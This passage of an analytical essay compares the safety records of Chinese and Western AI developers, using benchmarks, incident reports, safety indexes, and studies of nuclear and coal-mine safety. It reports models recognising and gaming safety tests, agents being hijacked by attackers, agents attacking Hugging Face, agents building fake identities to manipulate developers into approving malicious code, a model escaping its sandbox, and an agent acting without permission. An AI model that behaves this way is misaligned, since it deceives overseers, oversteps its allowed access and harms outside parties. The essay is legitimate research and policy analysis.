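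Two other comparisons also found little difference between the countries. One of them, *Not a Monolith* (2026), measured how often interacting AI agents settle into aggressive behaviour instead of cooperation. The average was 5.0 percent for both the Chinese and the Western models, but individual models ranged from 1 to 9 percent in the Chinese group and from 2 to 14 percent in the Western group. DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models tended to give in to aggression, while Alibaba's and Moonshot's resisted it. General statements about how "Chinese models" behave therefore average over developers that differ from one another about as much as Western developers do.

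The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested about 20 Chinese and Western models, including DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama, Claude, Gemini and GPT. According to Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, the findings are similar to those of Western laboratories. More capable models posed greater security risks, and models that reason at length before answering were more capable and less safe. Some models showed early signs of deception and of an ability to copy themselves, though none could carry out a complete cyberattack on its own. This agreement between a Chinese state laboratory and Western researchers about the dangers is reassuring, but it isn't fully independent, because the Shanghai researchers use some American tests.

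### Harmful requests and political answers

Chinese and American models differ much more clearly in tests of whether they obey malicious actors or censors. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 percent. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions and abandon the user's task.

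These tests mostly measure protection against misuse. A hijacked agent pursues an aim that neither its developer nor its user intended, but the aim comes from an attacker, not from the model's training. Weak protection still adds to misalignment risk, because an agent that strangers can redirect is harder for its owner to control. Open weights alone probably don't explain the gap, since one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was also open-weight. A late start might explain it, if DeepSeek put its limited resources into catching up before it worked on safeguards.

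CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win. Under the president's AI plan, it must evaluate Chinese models and look for vulnerabilities, and the commerce secretary introduced its DeepSeek results by saying that "American AI dominates". This justifies checking the figures but not dismissing them. Anyone can repeat the tests because DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters.

The American government's later tests do not show whether the gap has closed. CAISI measured the capability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, but published no results on harmful requests or hijacking. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 that July, they switched off the American models' safeguards to see what the models could do at their best. The test is therefore useful for comparing hacking skill, but not how well developers prevent its misuse.

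Political censorship provides the strongest evidence that a model's country of origin can affect its behaviour. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) measured how much more often 38 models refused questions about the party than other questions. The difference was greatest for Baidu's ERNIE and a small Qwen model, at 74 percentage points each. Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI showed essentially no difference, but Amazon's Nova, also an American model, showed a difference of 38 points.

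Refusal rates understate the influence of censorship, because a model can answer a question and still mislead. Qwen gave a propagandistic account in 94 percent of its answers to Chinese political questions, and DeepSeek in 78 percent. But Z.ai's GLM mostly gave accurate answers, so Chinese developers differ even on these questions.

The refusal study also shows that small samples can mislead badly. With eight samples per model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 seemed to discriminate by 88 points and one DeepSeek model by 75. With 32 samples, Kimi K2's figure fell to 9 points and the DeepSeek model's to slightly below zero. The sabotage scenario of Lynch and colleagues had only 20 runs per model.

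A Chinese model's behaviour may also depend on who runs it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to DeepSeek-R1 and several other models, most of them Western. R1's answers differed noticeably from the others, but answers from the version hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. An American customer could therefore use a model called R1 without encountering the behaviour that made R1 controversial.

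These findings support Jack Clark's prediction that AI from authoritarian countries will absorb authoritarianism. However, they suggest that the cause is one-party rule rather than state ownership or investment, since Baidu and Alibaba are private companies that have to obey the censor. It is also debatable whether censorship counts as misalignment, because a model that avoids the subject of Tiananmen Square is doing what its developer intended, though not what its user wanted. It would be more worrying if training a model to mislead its users about politics made it more likely to mislead them about other things, but the tests above don't show whether that happens.

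### Models that notice the test

A behaviour test is only useful if the model acts as it would outside the test. In its 2025 study, Anthropic asked Claude to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test. Claude misbehaved more when it concluded that the situation was real than when it concluded that it was a test.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing a test to noticing one nearly as often as American models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the finding to Neo Research and names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models. V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional.

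This complicates comparisons over time as well as between countries. Tests from 2025 may have made American models look better than they were, because the Chinese models more often acted as though the situation were real. If Chinese models score better in 2027, their developers may have made them safer, or the models may have become better at spotting a test. The problem was smaller in the sabotage scenario, where Kimi and DeepSeek mentioned the possibility of a test in at most two of 20 runs, though a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

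### What outsiders can see

Researchers can learn more about American companies than Chinese ones, but the reverse is true for models. American companies disclose more by choice, and more also comes out because employees resign publicly, families sue and journalists investigate. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had a long record of complaints to weigh for Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including disputes over how they treated staff who spoke out. For DeepSeek and Z.ai, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others gave credit for the absence of reported retaliation. That absence could mean that a company treats its staff well or that it operates where retaliation isn't reported.

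The Chinese models themselves are often easier to examine, because more of them are open-weight. The owner of a closed model such as Claude or GPT can monitor outsiders' tests, add safeguards and change the model. Researchers are therefore likely to find more faults in Chinese models and more scandals at American companies, even if neither country is worse.

Most of the testers are also American or British. They tend to look for the failures that worry people in their own countries, and they publish in English. Chinese researchers test American models too, as the Shanghai laboratory did, but China's regulators do not appear to publish reports on a rival's AI as CAISI does.

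### Why the known incidents are mostly American

Accidents are more direct evidence of the resulting risk than tests are. The most serious known accidents of 2026 involve American models. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which helped prompt Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. In another, according to Forkast, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol created fake identities on the live internet and tried to manipulate real software developers into approving malicious code. This happened in July during hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately switched off the models' safeguards. No harm resulted.

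Chinese models have had incidents too, though the known ones are milder. The Future of Life Institute records that an Alibaba agent acted without permission, and the institute's reviewers thought Alibaba had handled the incident properly. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes an August test in which Moonshot's model reached the public internet from an environment meant to contain it. The American start-up that ran the test reported the incident, and a dispute followed over whether the model or the test set-up was to blame.

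The number of incidents that the public hears about depends on three things:

known incidents = agent runs × chance of an incident per run × chance that it becomes public

A country can have fewer known incidents than another even if its agents are more dangerous. Suppose one country's developers carry out a million runs, one run in 50,000 goes seriously wrong, and half the failures become public. The public would know of ten incidents. If the other country's developers carry out half as many runs, one in 25,000 goes seriously wrong, and only one failure in 20 becomes public, the public would know of one incident, although that country's agents fail twice as often per run.

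Greater capability could explain much of why American models have been involved in more incidents. Breaking into a well-defended company takes skills that Chinese models have only recently begun to show, and Kimi K3 still made much less progress than its American rivals in a simulated attack. A weaker agent with the same bad tendencies would fail more often, and perhaps nobody would notice its failed attempts. If this explanation is right, serious incidents involving Chinese models should become more common as the models improve, even if their developers become no more careless.

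Fuller reporting is a better explanation for some kinds of incident than for others. If an agent deletes files inside its own developer's network, the public may learn of it only if the developer or an employee speaks up, which is more likely in the United States. But when an agent attacks another company, the victim can also report it. If a Chinese developer's agents had broken into an American platform, the platform would have had strong reason to say so, though Chinese censorship could still hide an attack on a Chinese victim. Few governments of any kind have a dependable system for collecting such reports. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led study from the World Internet Conference, found that fewer than 30 percent of 24 countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

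The explanation that matters most to critics of market-led AI is that American developers control their agents less well. Companies competing for customers might give their agents more freedom and fewer barriers than a cautious state would allow. Control clearly failed in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company against OpenAI's wishes. The British tests are weaker evidence, because a government institute removed the safeguards and connected the agents to the internet.

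To tell the three explanations apart, researchers would need the number of serious incidents per million agent runs, for models of similar strength under the same reporting requirements. No such figure seems to be public for either country. For now, the absence of a Chinese equivalent to the Hugging Face incident is modest evidence that Chinese agents have done less damage to outsiders abroad, but almost no evidence about what happens inside Chinese companies.

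## Can comparisons inside China or in other industries do better?

Even with good records of AI incidents, researchers would still be comparing two countries with different chips, laws and political systems. Comparing developers within China avoids much of this problem. DeepSeek and the Shanghai AI Laboratory face the same American export controls, answer to the same internet regulator and work under the same one-party government, so none of these can easily explain a difference between them. The match isn't perfect, since a rich company can rent more chips abroad than a poor one, but it is much closer than one between DeepSeek and OpenAI.

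A comparison within China can show what state direction does in a country that already has one-party rule, but not what it would do in a democracy. It will also tend to find small effects, because it compares developers that have a lot of state involvement with private developers that have only somewhat less.

### State laboratories and state investment

The Shanghai laboratory looks more careful than most private Chinese developers. It helped write a safety framework and has tested other developers' models for deception. But it is a public research laboratory that doesn't depend on selling a chatbot, and people who want to study AI safety are likely to apply there. Its record may therefore reflect its research role more than state ownership, and a private non-profit with the same role might have done as well.

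Companies that sell models are easier to compare with one another. In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, Z.ai, which has state capital from Beijing, scored 0.88. Alibaba Cloud, which had no state equity at the end of 2024, scored 0.87. DeepSeek, which took no outside money until that June, scored 0.47. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, but their scores don't suggest that state capital makes a developer either more or less careful.

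DeepSeek's score could later serve as a baseline, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, around the time the national AI fund invested. Comparing it with the score in a later edition might show whether the company became more careful after the state became a shareholder. But the same funding round brought in private investors and far more money than the state supplied, and either could also change how DeepSeek tests its models.

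A harder problem is that the state chooses whom to fund. Officials might prefer companies that already take care not to embarrass them, in which case state-backed developers would look safer even if state money changed nothing. Or officials might rescue weak companies that cut corners, which would make state money look dangerous. Comparing developers within China removes confounders such as export controls but adds this one.

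Researchers usually respond by comparing changes instead of levels. Suppose they record the share of models that come with published safety results, before and after a government guidance fund invests. The figures below are invented.

| Share of models with published safety results | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that received state investment | 20% | 32% | +12 points |
| Companies that did not | 10% | 18% | +8 points |

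A researcher who compared only the later figures would credit state investment with 14 points. One who followed only the state-backed companies would credit it with 12. Subtracting the change at the other companies leaves 4:

(32 − 20) − (18 − 10) = 4

The 4 points measure the effect of state investment only if the state-backed companies would otherwise have improved by 8 points too, which could easily be false. Zhipu took money from Beijing when it listed in Hong Kong, and a company preparing to list has its own reasons to publish more about its risks. Companies might also become more careful before the state invests, in the hope of attracting its money. The "before" figure would then be too high, and the effect would look too small.

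### Police contracts and facial recognition

Chinese facial recognition has enough companies for a serious study of this kind. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman asked whether access to police data helps a company develop products for private customers. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies, nearly all that existed, matched them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and found that 1,095 had won at least one. They then counted each company's new software and major upgrades, which Chinese companies must register with a ministry, and used a machine-learning model to sort the products by intended customer.

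A police contract brings money, reputation and contacts as well as data, so comparing winners with losers would mix all of these together. Beraja and colleagues compared winners with other winners instead. They called a contract data-rich if the local authorities had bought an above-median number of high-resolution cameras per resident by the time they awarded it, and data-scarce otherwise. Their estimate was then:

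effect of richer data = (output after a data-rich contract − output before)
− (output after a data-scarce contract − output before)

Three years after its first police contract, a company had released about 1.9 more commercial products if the contract was data-rich than if it was data-scarce, a 20 percent increase over its earlier output. It had also released 2.9 more products for government, a 52 percent increase. Working for the police therefore didn't crowd out commercial work. Commercial output rose by about 5.8 products even after data-scarce contracts, though that figure includes any other effects of getting a contract.

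The authorities did not award the contracts at random. Companies that won data-rich contracts had an average capitalisation of $35.3 million, compared with $19.9 million for winners of data-scarce ones, and had already produced more software. The method accounts for differences that stay constant over time. It would fail if the gap between the two groups had already been widening before the contracts began, but Beraja and colleagues found no sign of this. The result also held for companies that won their first contract outside their home province, where local connections are less likely to explain their success.

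This is credible evidence that the Chinese state can affect what AI companies produce. It also bears on a dispute about government data. Cheng and Lim found that contracts tightly restrict how companies may use this data. Beraja and colleagues did not observe how much data a company received, but inferred it from the number of local cameras. Their explanation doesn't require a company to keep any footage, though, because its commercial products can still benefit if it can reuse an algorithm it trained on the footage.

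The study does not measure safety. A company that released two more products might have tested them more thoroughly or hardly at all, and the registry would look the same. A facial-recognition system that picks out the wrong person has made an error, which is different from pursuing an aim of its own. More government software might mean more surveillance, but that harm comes from AI doing what the police want.

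The method also holds constant much of what people mean by state direction, because every company in the main comparison worked for the police. The results therefore can't show whether serving the state makes a developer more careful. A study of safety would need to compare many companies with different amounts of state involvement. China has hundreds of facial-recognition companies with government contracts but only about a dozen developers near the frontier. Researchers could study smaller developers instead. For example, if a city had too little money to give every applicant a computing voucher and chose recipients by lottery, researchers could compare the winners' safety testing with the losers'.

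### A public model in a market democracy

A publicly funded developer in a democracy could help separate the effects of state direction from those of one-party rule. Switzerland's Apertus project is the clearest example so far. Public institutions led it, but the technical report *Apertus* (2025) thanks the telecoms company Swisscom and researchers at Hugging Face, so private companies contributed too.

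Apertus provides little evidence about misalignment because it is small. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, compared with about three trillion for Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5. Apertus has never been close to the frontier, so its developers had little reason to run the expensive tests that a frontier model needs.

The small scale also affects the incentives. Nobody in Switzerland expected Apertus to win a race with China or repay billions of francs. If a government spent as much as OpenAI does, ministers who had promised results, and perhaps generals who wanted the model first, might press researchers to release it early, much as investors would. Apertus is evidence about publicly funded university research, which may be very different from a national AI programme.

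### Nuclear reactors that changed hands

Older industries have run dangerous technology under different kinds of owners for decades, and some keep good accident records. American nuclear power provides one of the best tests of how the profit motive affects safety. When many states opened their electricity markets to competition around 2000, about half of the country's reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

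Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared how safety changed at these reactors and at reactors that stayed with their utilities. She looked at unplanned power changes that indicated a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. All four fell at the reactors with new owners relative to the others. The estimates were noisy because such events are rare, but safety had at least not deteriorated, even though output had risen by about 10 percentage points, which one might expect to cause more accidents.

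Hausman thinks the new owners took better care of their reactors because they had more to lose from an accident. A reactor costs little to run once it is built, so each day of an unplanned shutdown loses its owner a lot of potential profit. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less reason to worry about this.

The improvement may be smaller than it first seemed. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and method of research on unplanned shutdowns. The effect shrank considerably, and when they left out 2008 and 2009, chance could explain it. Hausman replied to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). The evidence that market prices made reactors safer is therefore weak, but Lei and Tsai did not find that market prices made them more dangerous.

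Many of the utilities that sold reactors were already private companies. The sales mainly changed how reactor owners earned money, so they test one part of an economic system and provide little evidence about state ownership. The result also depended on a regulator with the power to close an unsafe plant. Hausman warns that it might not hold with weaker regulation, or at a plant that was about to close and had no future profits to protect.

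Other countries also can't assume that they would get the same result. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) extended the research on reliability, meaning how much of the time a reactor can run, to 38 countries. Market reforms were accompanied by large improvements in the United States and Canada and by modest or no improvements elsewhere. Its comparison of France and the United States also shows that comparing two countries can lead to opposite conclusions in different decades about whether monopolies or markets run reactors better. A 1993 study found French reactors more reliable and partly credited France's single national monopoly, which could pass lessons from one plant to another. But from 2009 to 2018, American reactors were available 92 percent of the time and French ones 73 percent.

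### Former officials and dead workers

Political connections seem to have made Chinese workplaces more dangerous. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) studied publicly listed companies in mining, chemicals, metals and construction between 2008 and 2013. They counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had been at least a vice-mayor of the city where it was based, or had held a provincial or national post of similar rank. Their data covered 1,332 deaths over 1,475 company-years (one company in one year).

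Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year for every 1,000 workers, and unconnected ones had 0.024. The connected companies were also larger, and might have done more dangerous work. Fisman and Wang therefore looked at companies that gained or lost a connected executive, and compared each company's connected years with its unconnected ones. The death rate was still more than twice as high in the connected years. Even in this comparison, connections were not random, since a company might hire a former vice-mayor because it was about to start something dangerous.

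Connections may have led to deaths by protecting companies from inspectors until a fatal accident happened. In years without a fatal accident, the press reported major safety violations at 4.6 percent of unconnected companies and at none of the similar connected ones, though the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the gap. In years with a fatal accident, the two rates were almost identical.

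The size of the state's stake in a company predicted deaths less consistently than connections did. The state held larger stakes in connected companies, but controlling for this did not change the result for connections. If the state uses its shares to place former officials in management, however, part of ownership's effect comes through connections, and a comparison that holds connections constant leaves that part out.

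Many provinces adopted laws known as "no safety, no promotion", which made officials' careers depend on meeting limits on workplace deaths. Death rates fell after these laws, mainly at connected companies. Those companies' pollution fines also fell, which Fisman and Wang interpret as a sign that executives had switched to using their influence to avoid pollution rules instead of safety rules. If a government rewarded officials for preventing one kind of AI failure, well-connected developers might similarly prevent that failure but take fewer precautions against others.

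### Who inspects a state-owned coal mine

Coal mines allow a comparison between two forms of state control. In March 1998, China's central government handed its most important state-owned mines to the provinces, along with the power to supervise their safety. The provinces received the taxes from the mines, so they gained from higher production. In February 2001, a new national agency took back the supervision of safety, but the provinces kept managing the mines. *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2011) compares death rates in 22 provinces before, during and after provincial supervision.

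From 1995 to 2005, these mines averaged about 2.5 deaths per million tons of coal. Local control raised the death rate by roughly half that average. The increase was concentrated in provinces where the vice-governor responsible for safety had been born locally. During local control, death rates in those provinces were about twice as high as in other provinces, although there had been no such gap before 1998. Jia and Nie argue that a local vice-governor could more easily arrange bribes with mine managers, because bribery requires trust.

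Jia and Nie found no evidence for a different explanation, that local vice-governors went to provinces where mines were already becoming more dangerous. The drop after 2001 is harder to interpret because they didn't know why the central government took supervision back. If it did so because of a bad run of accidents, some of the drop would probably have happened anyway. The published version, *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (2017), describes local control as "correlated" with higher death rates, a weaker claim than the draft's.

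The state owned all of these mines throughout, so ownership can't explain why their death rates changed. What changed was whether the government that supervised safety also gained from production. This is a reason to ask who inspects a state-backed AI developer, and whether the inspector's career depends on the developer's success.

Taking over private mines may not solve this problem. Shanxi province forced its coal companies to merge partly to improve safety and to stop corrupt officials from profiting from private mines. China Labour Bulletin, a labour-rights group, accepted that the province was sincere but called it "untenable" to rely on nationalisation alone, because officials and mine owners had been colluding. State-owned mines still need outside pressure. Sxcoal's *China's safety regulator issues guidelines to strengthen work safety* (2026) reports that in September the national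 regulator told state coal companies to appoint managers with relevant professional backgrounds and practical experience.

### Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk

The forum commenter who answered Garrison Lovely cited two Soviet accidents to show that countries without capitalism also mishandle dangerous technology. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. In 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a safety test. Soviet specialists had known that its control rods could briefly speed up the nuclear reaction as they entered the core, but had not properly warned the operators.

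Neither the laboratory nor the power station had shareholders, so profit can't have caused the accidents. Both accidents show that public ownership doesn't guarantee safety. They also show how secrecy can do harm, by hiding a danger from operators or keeping doctors from knowing what was killing their patients.

But two accidents can't show how often accidents like these happen. If a disaster happened once in some period, the expected number for that period could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6, using the usual 95 percent range for rare events. The Soviet Union might have been very unlucky to have Chernobyl, or lucky to avoid several more such disasters. People also cite these cases because they ended badly, and nobody has a full count of the Soviet laboratories and reactors that were run just as carelessly but never had a disaster, or whose accidents stayed secret.

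Private companies have had disasters too. In *Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines*, Ramseyer blames the 2011 Fukushima disaster partly on limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose no more than they invested. He argues that because Tokyo Electric would never have had to pay the full cost of a meltdown, it built reactors on a coast that suffers massive earthquakes and tsunamis every century. A Soviet official couldn't have paid for Chernobyl either. The two disasters show that both private and state owners can fail, but not which fail more often.

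### What carries over to misalignment

None of these studies compares state direction of an industry with market direction. Each examines a change to a smaller part of the system, so its result is easier to trust but harder to apply to a whole country.

| Study | What differed | Closest question about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beraja and colleagues | How much police data came with a contract | Does state data help companies develop more products? |
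| Hausman | Whether reactors earned market or regulated prices | Does the profit motive reduce safety under a strict regulator? |
| Fisman and Wang | Whether an executive had held high office | Do ties to officials protect a careless developer? |
| Jia and Nie | Which level of government supervised state mines | Should a government that gains from a developer also inspect it? |

The lesson about inspectors probably carries over to AI best, because it concerns officials and managers more than coal. Chinese provinces invest in AI companies and promote officials who deliver visible successes, so a provincial official has some of the same reasons to overlook a problem as one did in 1998. The parallel is imperfect because a national regulator oversees China's chatbots. The lesson could also apply in America, where a government that buys AI for its armed forces and wants to stay ahead of China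 may be reluctant to delay a developer it depends on.

The result for nuclear plants applies less well to AI. Reactor owners had reason to prevent malfunctions because a malfunction could stop them from selling power. A developer may keep earning money from a misaligned model. The model's flattery may even increase that income, and customers may never notice occasional deception. The American government made Anthropic switch off two models in June 2026, so it can impose something like a reactor shutdown. But AI has no long-established regulator that routinely inspects developers and uses agreed standards to decide when a model must be shut down. A start-up running out of money also resembles the plant that Hausman worried about, because it has little future income to lose.

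The older industries also have hazards that engineers understand. Methane explodes in coal mines, and miners know how to measure it and drain it away. Jia and Nie describe an explosion in Henan that killed 32 miners after gas had been above the permitted level for 22 hours and managers had ignored the warning. Nuclear engineers have had decades of accidents and near-accidents to learn from, the subject of *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* (Blandford and May, 2012). AI developers can't measure misalignment as reliably as miners measure methane, and a model, unlike a gas, might behave differently when it detects an inspection. Even a conscientious inspector with no ties to the company could therefore approve a dangerous model.

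Researchers studying other industries can also count deaths or fires, outcomes that AI developers can't yet supply. Published safety tests are a poor substitute, because pressure can change what people report without changing what they do. Bizet (2017) found that closer local monitoring of French nuclear plants made managers comply better with reporting rules but did not make them take more care. Counting reports would therefore make the closely watched plants look more dangerous, while counting published AI tests could make a closely watched developer look safer when it had only become more willing to publish.

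Serious AI accidents are also too rare for the methods that worked in mines. Suppose researchers followed ten state-backed developers and ten others for two years, and each of the others had a one-in-four chance of a serious incident in any year. The researchers would expect five incidents among the others. If state backing halved the risk, they would expect two or three among the state-backed developers, and chance alone often produces a gap that small. Counting minor incidents as well would give them larger numbers, but they would have to assume that whatever prevents small failures also prevents catastrophic ones. Hausman had to make the same assumption about reactors, where it is easier to defend because a cooling system malfunction can start a meltdown. Nobody knows whether a model that cheats on a programming test is more likely to do something far worse when it becomes more capable.

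## How far could the confounds change the answer?

In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, the five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74. (These averages, and all the calculations from the index below, are the author's own arithmetic, not the institute's.) State direction might explain the gap of 1.04 points, but so might one-party rule, China's late start, American chip export controls, or the methods and models that Chinese developers borrow. If these effects simply add up, then:

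−1.04 = state direction + one-party rule + late start + chip controls + borrowing

One equation with five unknowns has infinitely many solutions. State direction could account for the whole gap while the other four factors have no effect, or it could raise Chinese scores by half a point while the other four together lower them by 1.54 points. Two countries give only one comparison, so we can't tell from their data which solution is right.

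### Why more companies don't help much

Studying more of China's dozens of AI developers would not solve the problem, because they share the country's conditions. Medical researchers meet the same difficulty when they give a treatment to a whole hospital. In a Thai trial of a therapy for older adults with depression, one hospital offered 41 participants the therapy alongside usual care, and another offered 41 participants only usual care. In *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design*, Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (2023) objected that nobody could separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of being at that hospital.

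A statistical test compares the effect with the variation that chance would produce, and here the relevant variation is between hospitals. The number of independent pieces of information about that variation is the number of hospitals minus two. This trial had only two hospitals, so it had none, and a thousand more patients would not have changed that. Jamshidi-Naeini and colleagues concluded that the results could show an association but not a cause.

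In a comparison of China with the United States, the countries are the hospitals and the developers are the patients. Suppose that a share ρ of the variation in safety scores comes from conditions that all companies in a country have in common, and the rest from the companies themselves. Then *m* companies from one country provide as much information as this number of independent ones:

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

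If ρ is 0.3, three companies count as 1.9 independent companies, ten as 2.7 and a hundred as 3.3. Adding more companies never raises the figure above 1/ρ, or about 3.3. The same limit applies to SemiAnalysis's count of safety disclosures for 857 Chinese models, because all the models come from one country. Nobody can estimate ρ from these two countries, since any difference between them might be the effect of state direction.

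*Assessing the Effects of a Real-Life Contact Intervention on Prejudice* quotes a rule of thumb that trials comparing whole groups need at least eight to ten groups in each condition to have a good chance of detecting a difference. Comparing two economic systems would therefore require at least 16 to 20 countries with leading AI developers, but the index covers companies from only three.

### Which way each difference pushes

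The direction of a bias can be useful even when its size is unknown. If every bias made China look less safe than state direction alone would make it, a poor Chinese result would be weak evidence against state direction, and a good one would be strong evidence for it. The table gives the likely direction of each bias for two kinds of measure. These are judgements based on how each difference seems to work, not estimates.

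| Difference or problem | Effect on scores for published safety practice | Effect on counts of known incidents |
|---|---|---|
| One-party rule | China looks worse, because companies and critics publish less | China looks better, because censors can hide accidents |
| Late start | China looks worse, because weaker models need less testing | China looks better, because weaker agents do less damage |
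| Chip export controls | **Unknown**: less computing power for tests, but more time between models | China looks better, because its developers can run fewer agents |
| Borrowed methods and models | The gap looks smaller, because developers copy safety frameworks | The gap looks smaller, because faults spread too |
| The race between the countries | **Unknown** | **Unknown** |
| Private ownership in China and state power in America | State direction seems to matter less than it does | State direction seems to matter less than it does |
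| Mostly Western evaluators | China looks worse, because some indicators involve Western institutions | **Unknown** |

The late start belongs in the table only to the extent that state direction did not cause it.

One-party rule, the late start and the choice of indicators all lower China's score for published practice, so the index probably makes state direction look worse than it is. Incident counts probably make it look better than it is. Critics of either system could choose the measure that supports their case. We can't assume that averaging the two measures cancels the biases, because nobody knows how large they are and the unknown entries could outweigh the rest.

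The institute tries to reduce one of these biases by giving its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, so that they don't expect Chinese companies to document their own rules the way Western companies do. But reviewers still can't see tests that a company has kept private.

### Reworking the index scores

Of these differences, the late start is the easiest to examine, because the index also includes companies from market economies that are behind the frontier. A rough way to allow for it is to leave out the American leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and add France's Mistral.

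| Companies from market economies | Their average | Lead over the Chinese average of 0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| All five American companies | 1.78 | 1.04 |
| All five American companies and Mistral | 1.54 | 0.80 |
| Meta and xAI | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Meta, xAI and Mistral | 0.77 | 0.03 |

Nearly the whole gap disappears. On these figures, the large difference is between three American companies and the other six. The grades for existential safety, the domain closest to misalignment, follow the same pattern. That domain covers a company's strategy for controlling very capable AI, its monitoring of its own models and its safety research. The three leaders each earned a D or D+, and the other six all earned an F. But F is the lowest grade, so it could hide differences among the six.

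A rank test measures how likely it is that chance alone would put the Chinese companies so low. If the nine companies are ranked from 1 for the lowest score to 9 for the highest, the Chinese companies are in places 2, 4 and 5, which add up to 11. There are 84 ways to pick three companies from nine, and 16 of them give a total of 11 or less. So if nationality had nothing to do with the scores, the Chinese companies would still rank this low or lower about 19 percent of the time. Researchers usually want a figure below 5 percent before they dismiss chance.

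The result depends heavily on Mistral. Without it, only 4 of the 56 possible trios, about 7 percent, rank as low as the Chinese companies. If the Chinese companies had taken the bottom three places among all nine, only 1 of the 84 possible trios would have ranked that low, and chance would have been an unlikely explanation. Even that would only have suggested that something about being Chinese mattered, which could have been state direction, censorship or the chip controls.

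### Who counts as a leader?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three highest safety scores, so leaving them out is bound to make American companies look less safe. The reason for leaving them out has to be their capability, measured separately, because removing them for their scores would make the argument circular.

Epoch AI's capability index allows this for eight of the nine companies. The table uses each company's highest score among models released before the institute's cut-off date of 3 June 2026. It omits Mistral because the index's latest scores for Mistral were not available for this report.

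| Company | Capability score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.3 | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 158.3 | 2.66 |
| Google DeepMind | 155.1 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 154.6 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 154.3 | 0.65 |
| Alibaba | 153.2 | 0.87 |
| Z.ai | 150.7 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 149.7 | 0.47 |

The same three companies lead, so the calculation still holds, but only narrowly, because Google DeepMind is half a point ahead of Meta and the margin of error for each is more than ten points. The leaders also change with the measure used. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists the March leaders on the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, as Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, all within 25 points of one another. Without the top three, the remaining companies are OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, which average 1.31, well above the Chinese companies. Leaving out OpenAI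 as well lowers the average to 0.83.

Which developers count as leaders also depends on the date. According to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), one or two developers at a time held the lead for most of the period since late 2022, but several others, including Meta, Moonshot and Z.ai, came close in the six weeks to mid-July 2026. A researcher who defined the leaders in July might have left out a Chinese company.

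We can avoid choosing a cut-off by fitting a straight line through the capability and safety scores of the five American companies. At the Chinese companies' average capability, the line predicts a safety score of 0.73, almost exactly their actual average of 0.74. This match isn't strong evidence that capability explains the whole difference in safety scores, because the line is based on only five companies and extends below the weakest of them. Its 95 percent range at that point runs from below zero to about 2.8, which covers most of the scale.

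With so few companies, the choice of any one of them can reverse the result. The institute kept DeepSeek in the index although DeepSeek had no top-ten model at the time of selection. Without DeepSeek, the Chinese average rises to 0.88, and the Chinese companies beat the group of Meta, xAI and Mistral. Mistral is also a doubtful match, since its Medium 3 model was far weaker in 2025 than any of the Chinese models in the table above.

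The gap was wider a year earlier. In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 index, which did not include Mistral or Alibaba, xAI and Meta averaged 1.15, while Zhipu and DeepSeek averaged 0.50. The gap has since narrowed partly because xAI's score fell from 1.23 to 0.65. Capability would have appeared to explain about half the difference between the countries in 2025, but might appear to explain nearly all of it in 2026.

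The index also measures practice rather than risk, so equal scores in the two countries would not show whether the risks were equal. For example, OpenAI came second in the index, yet its agents attacked Hugging Face.

### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

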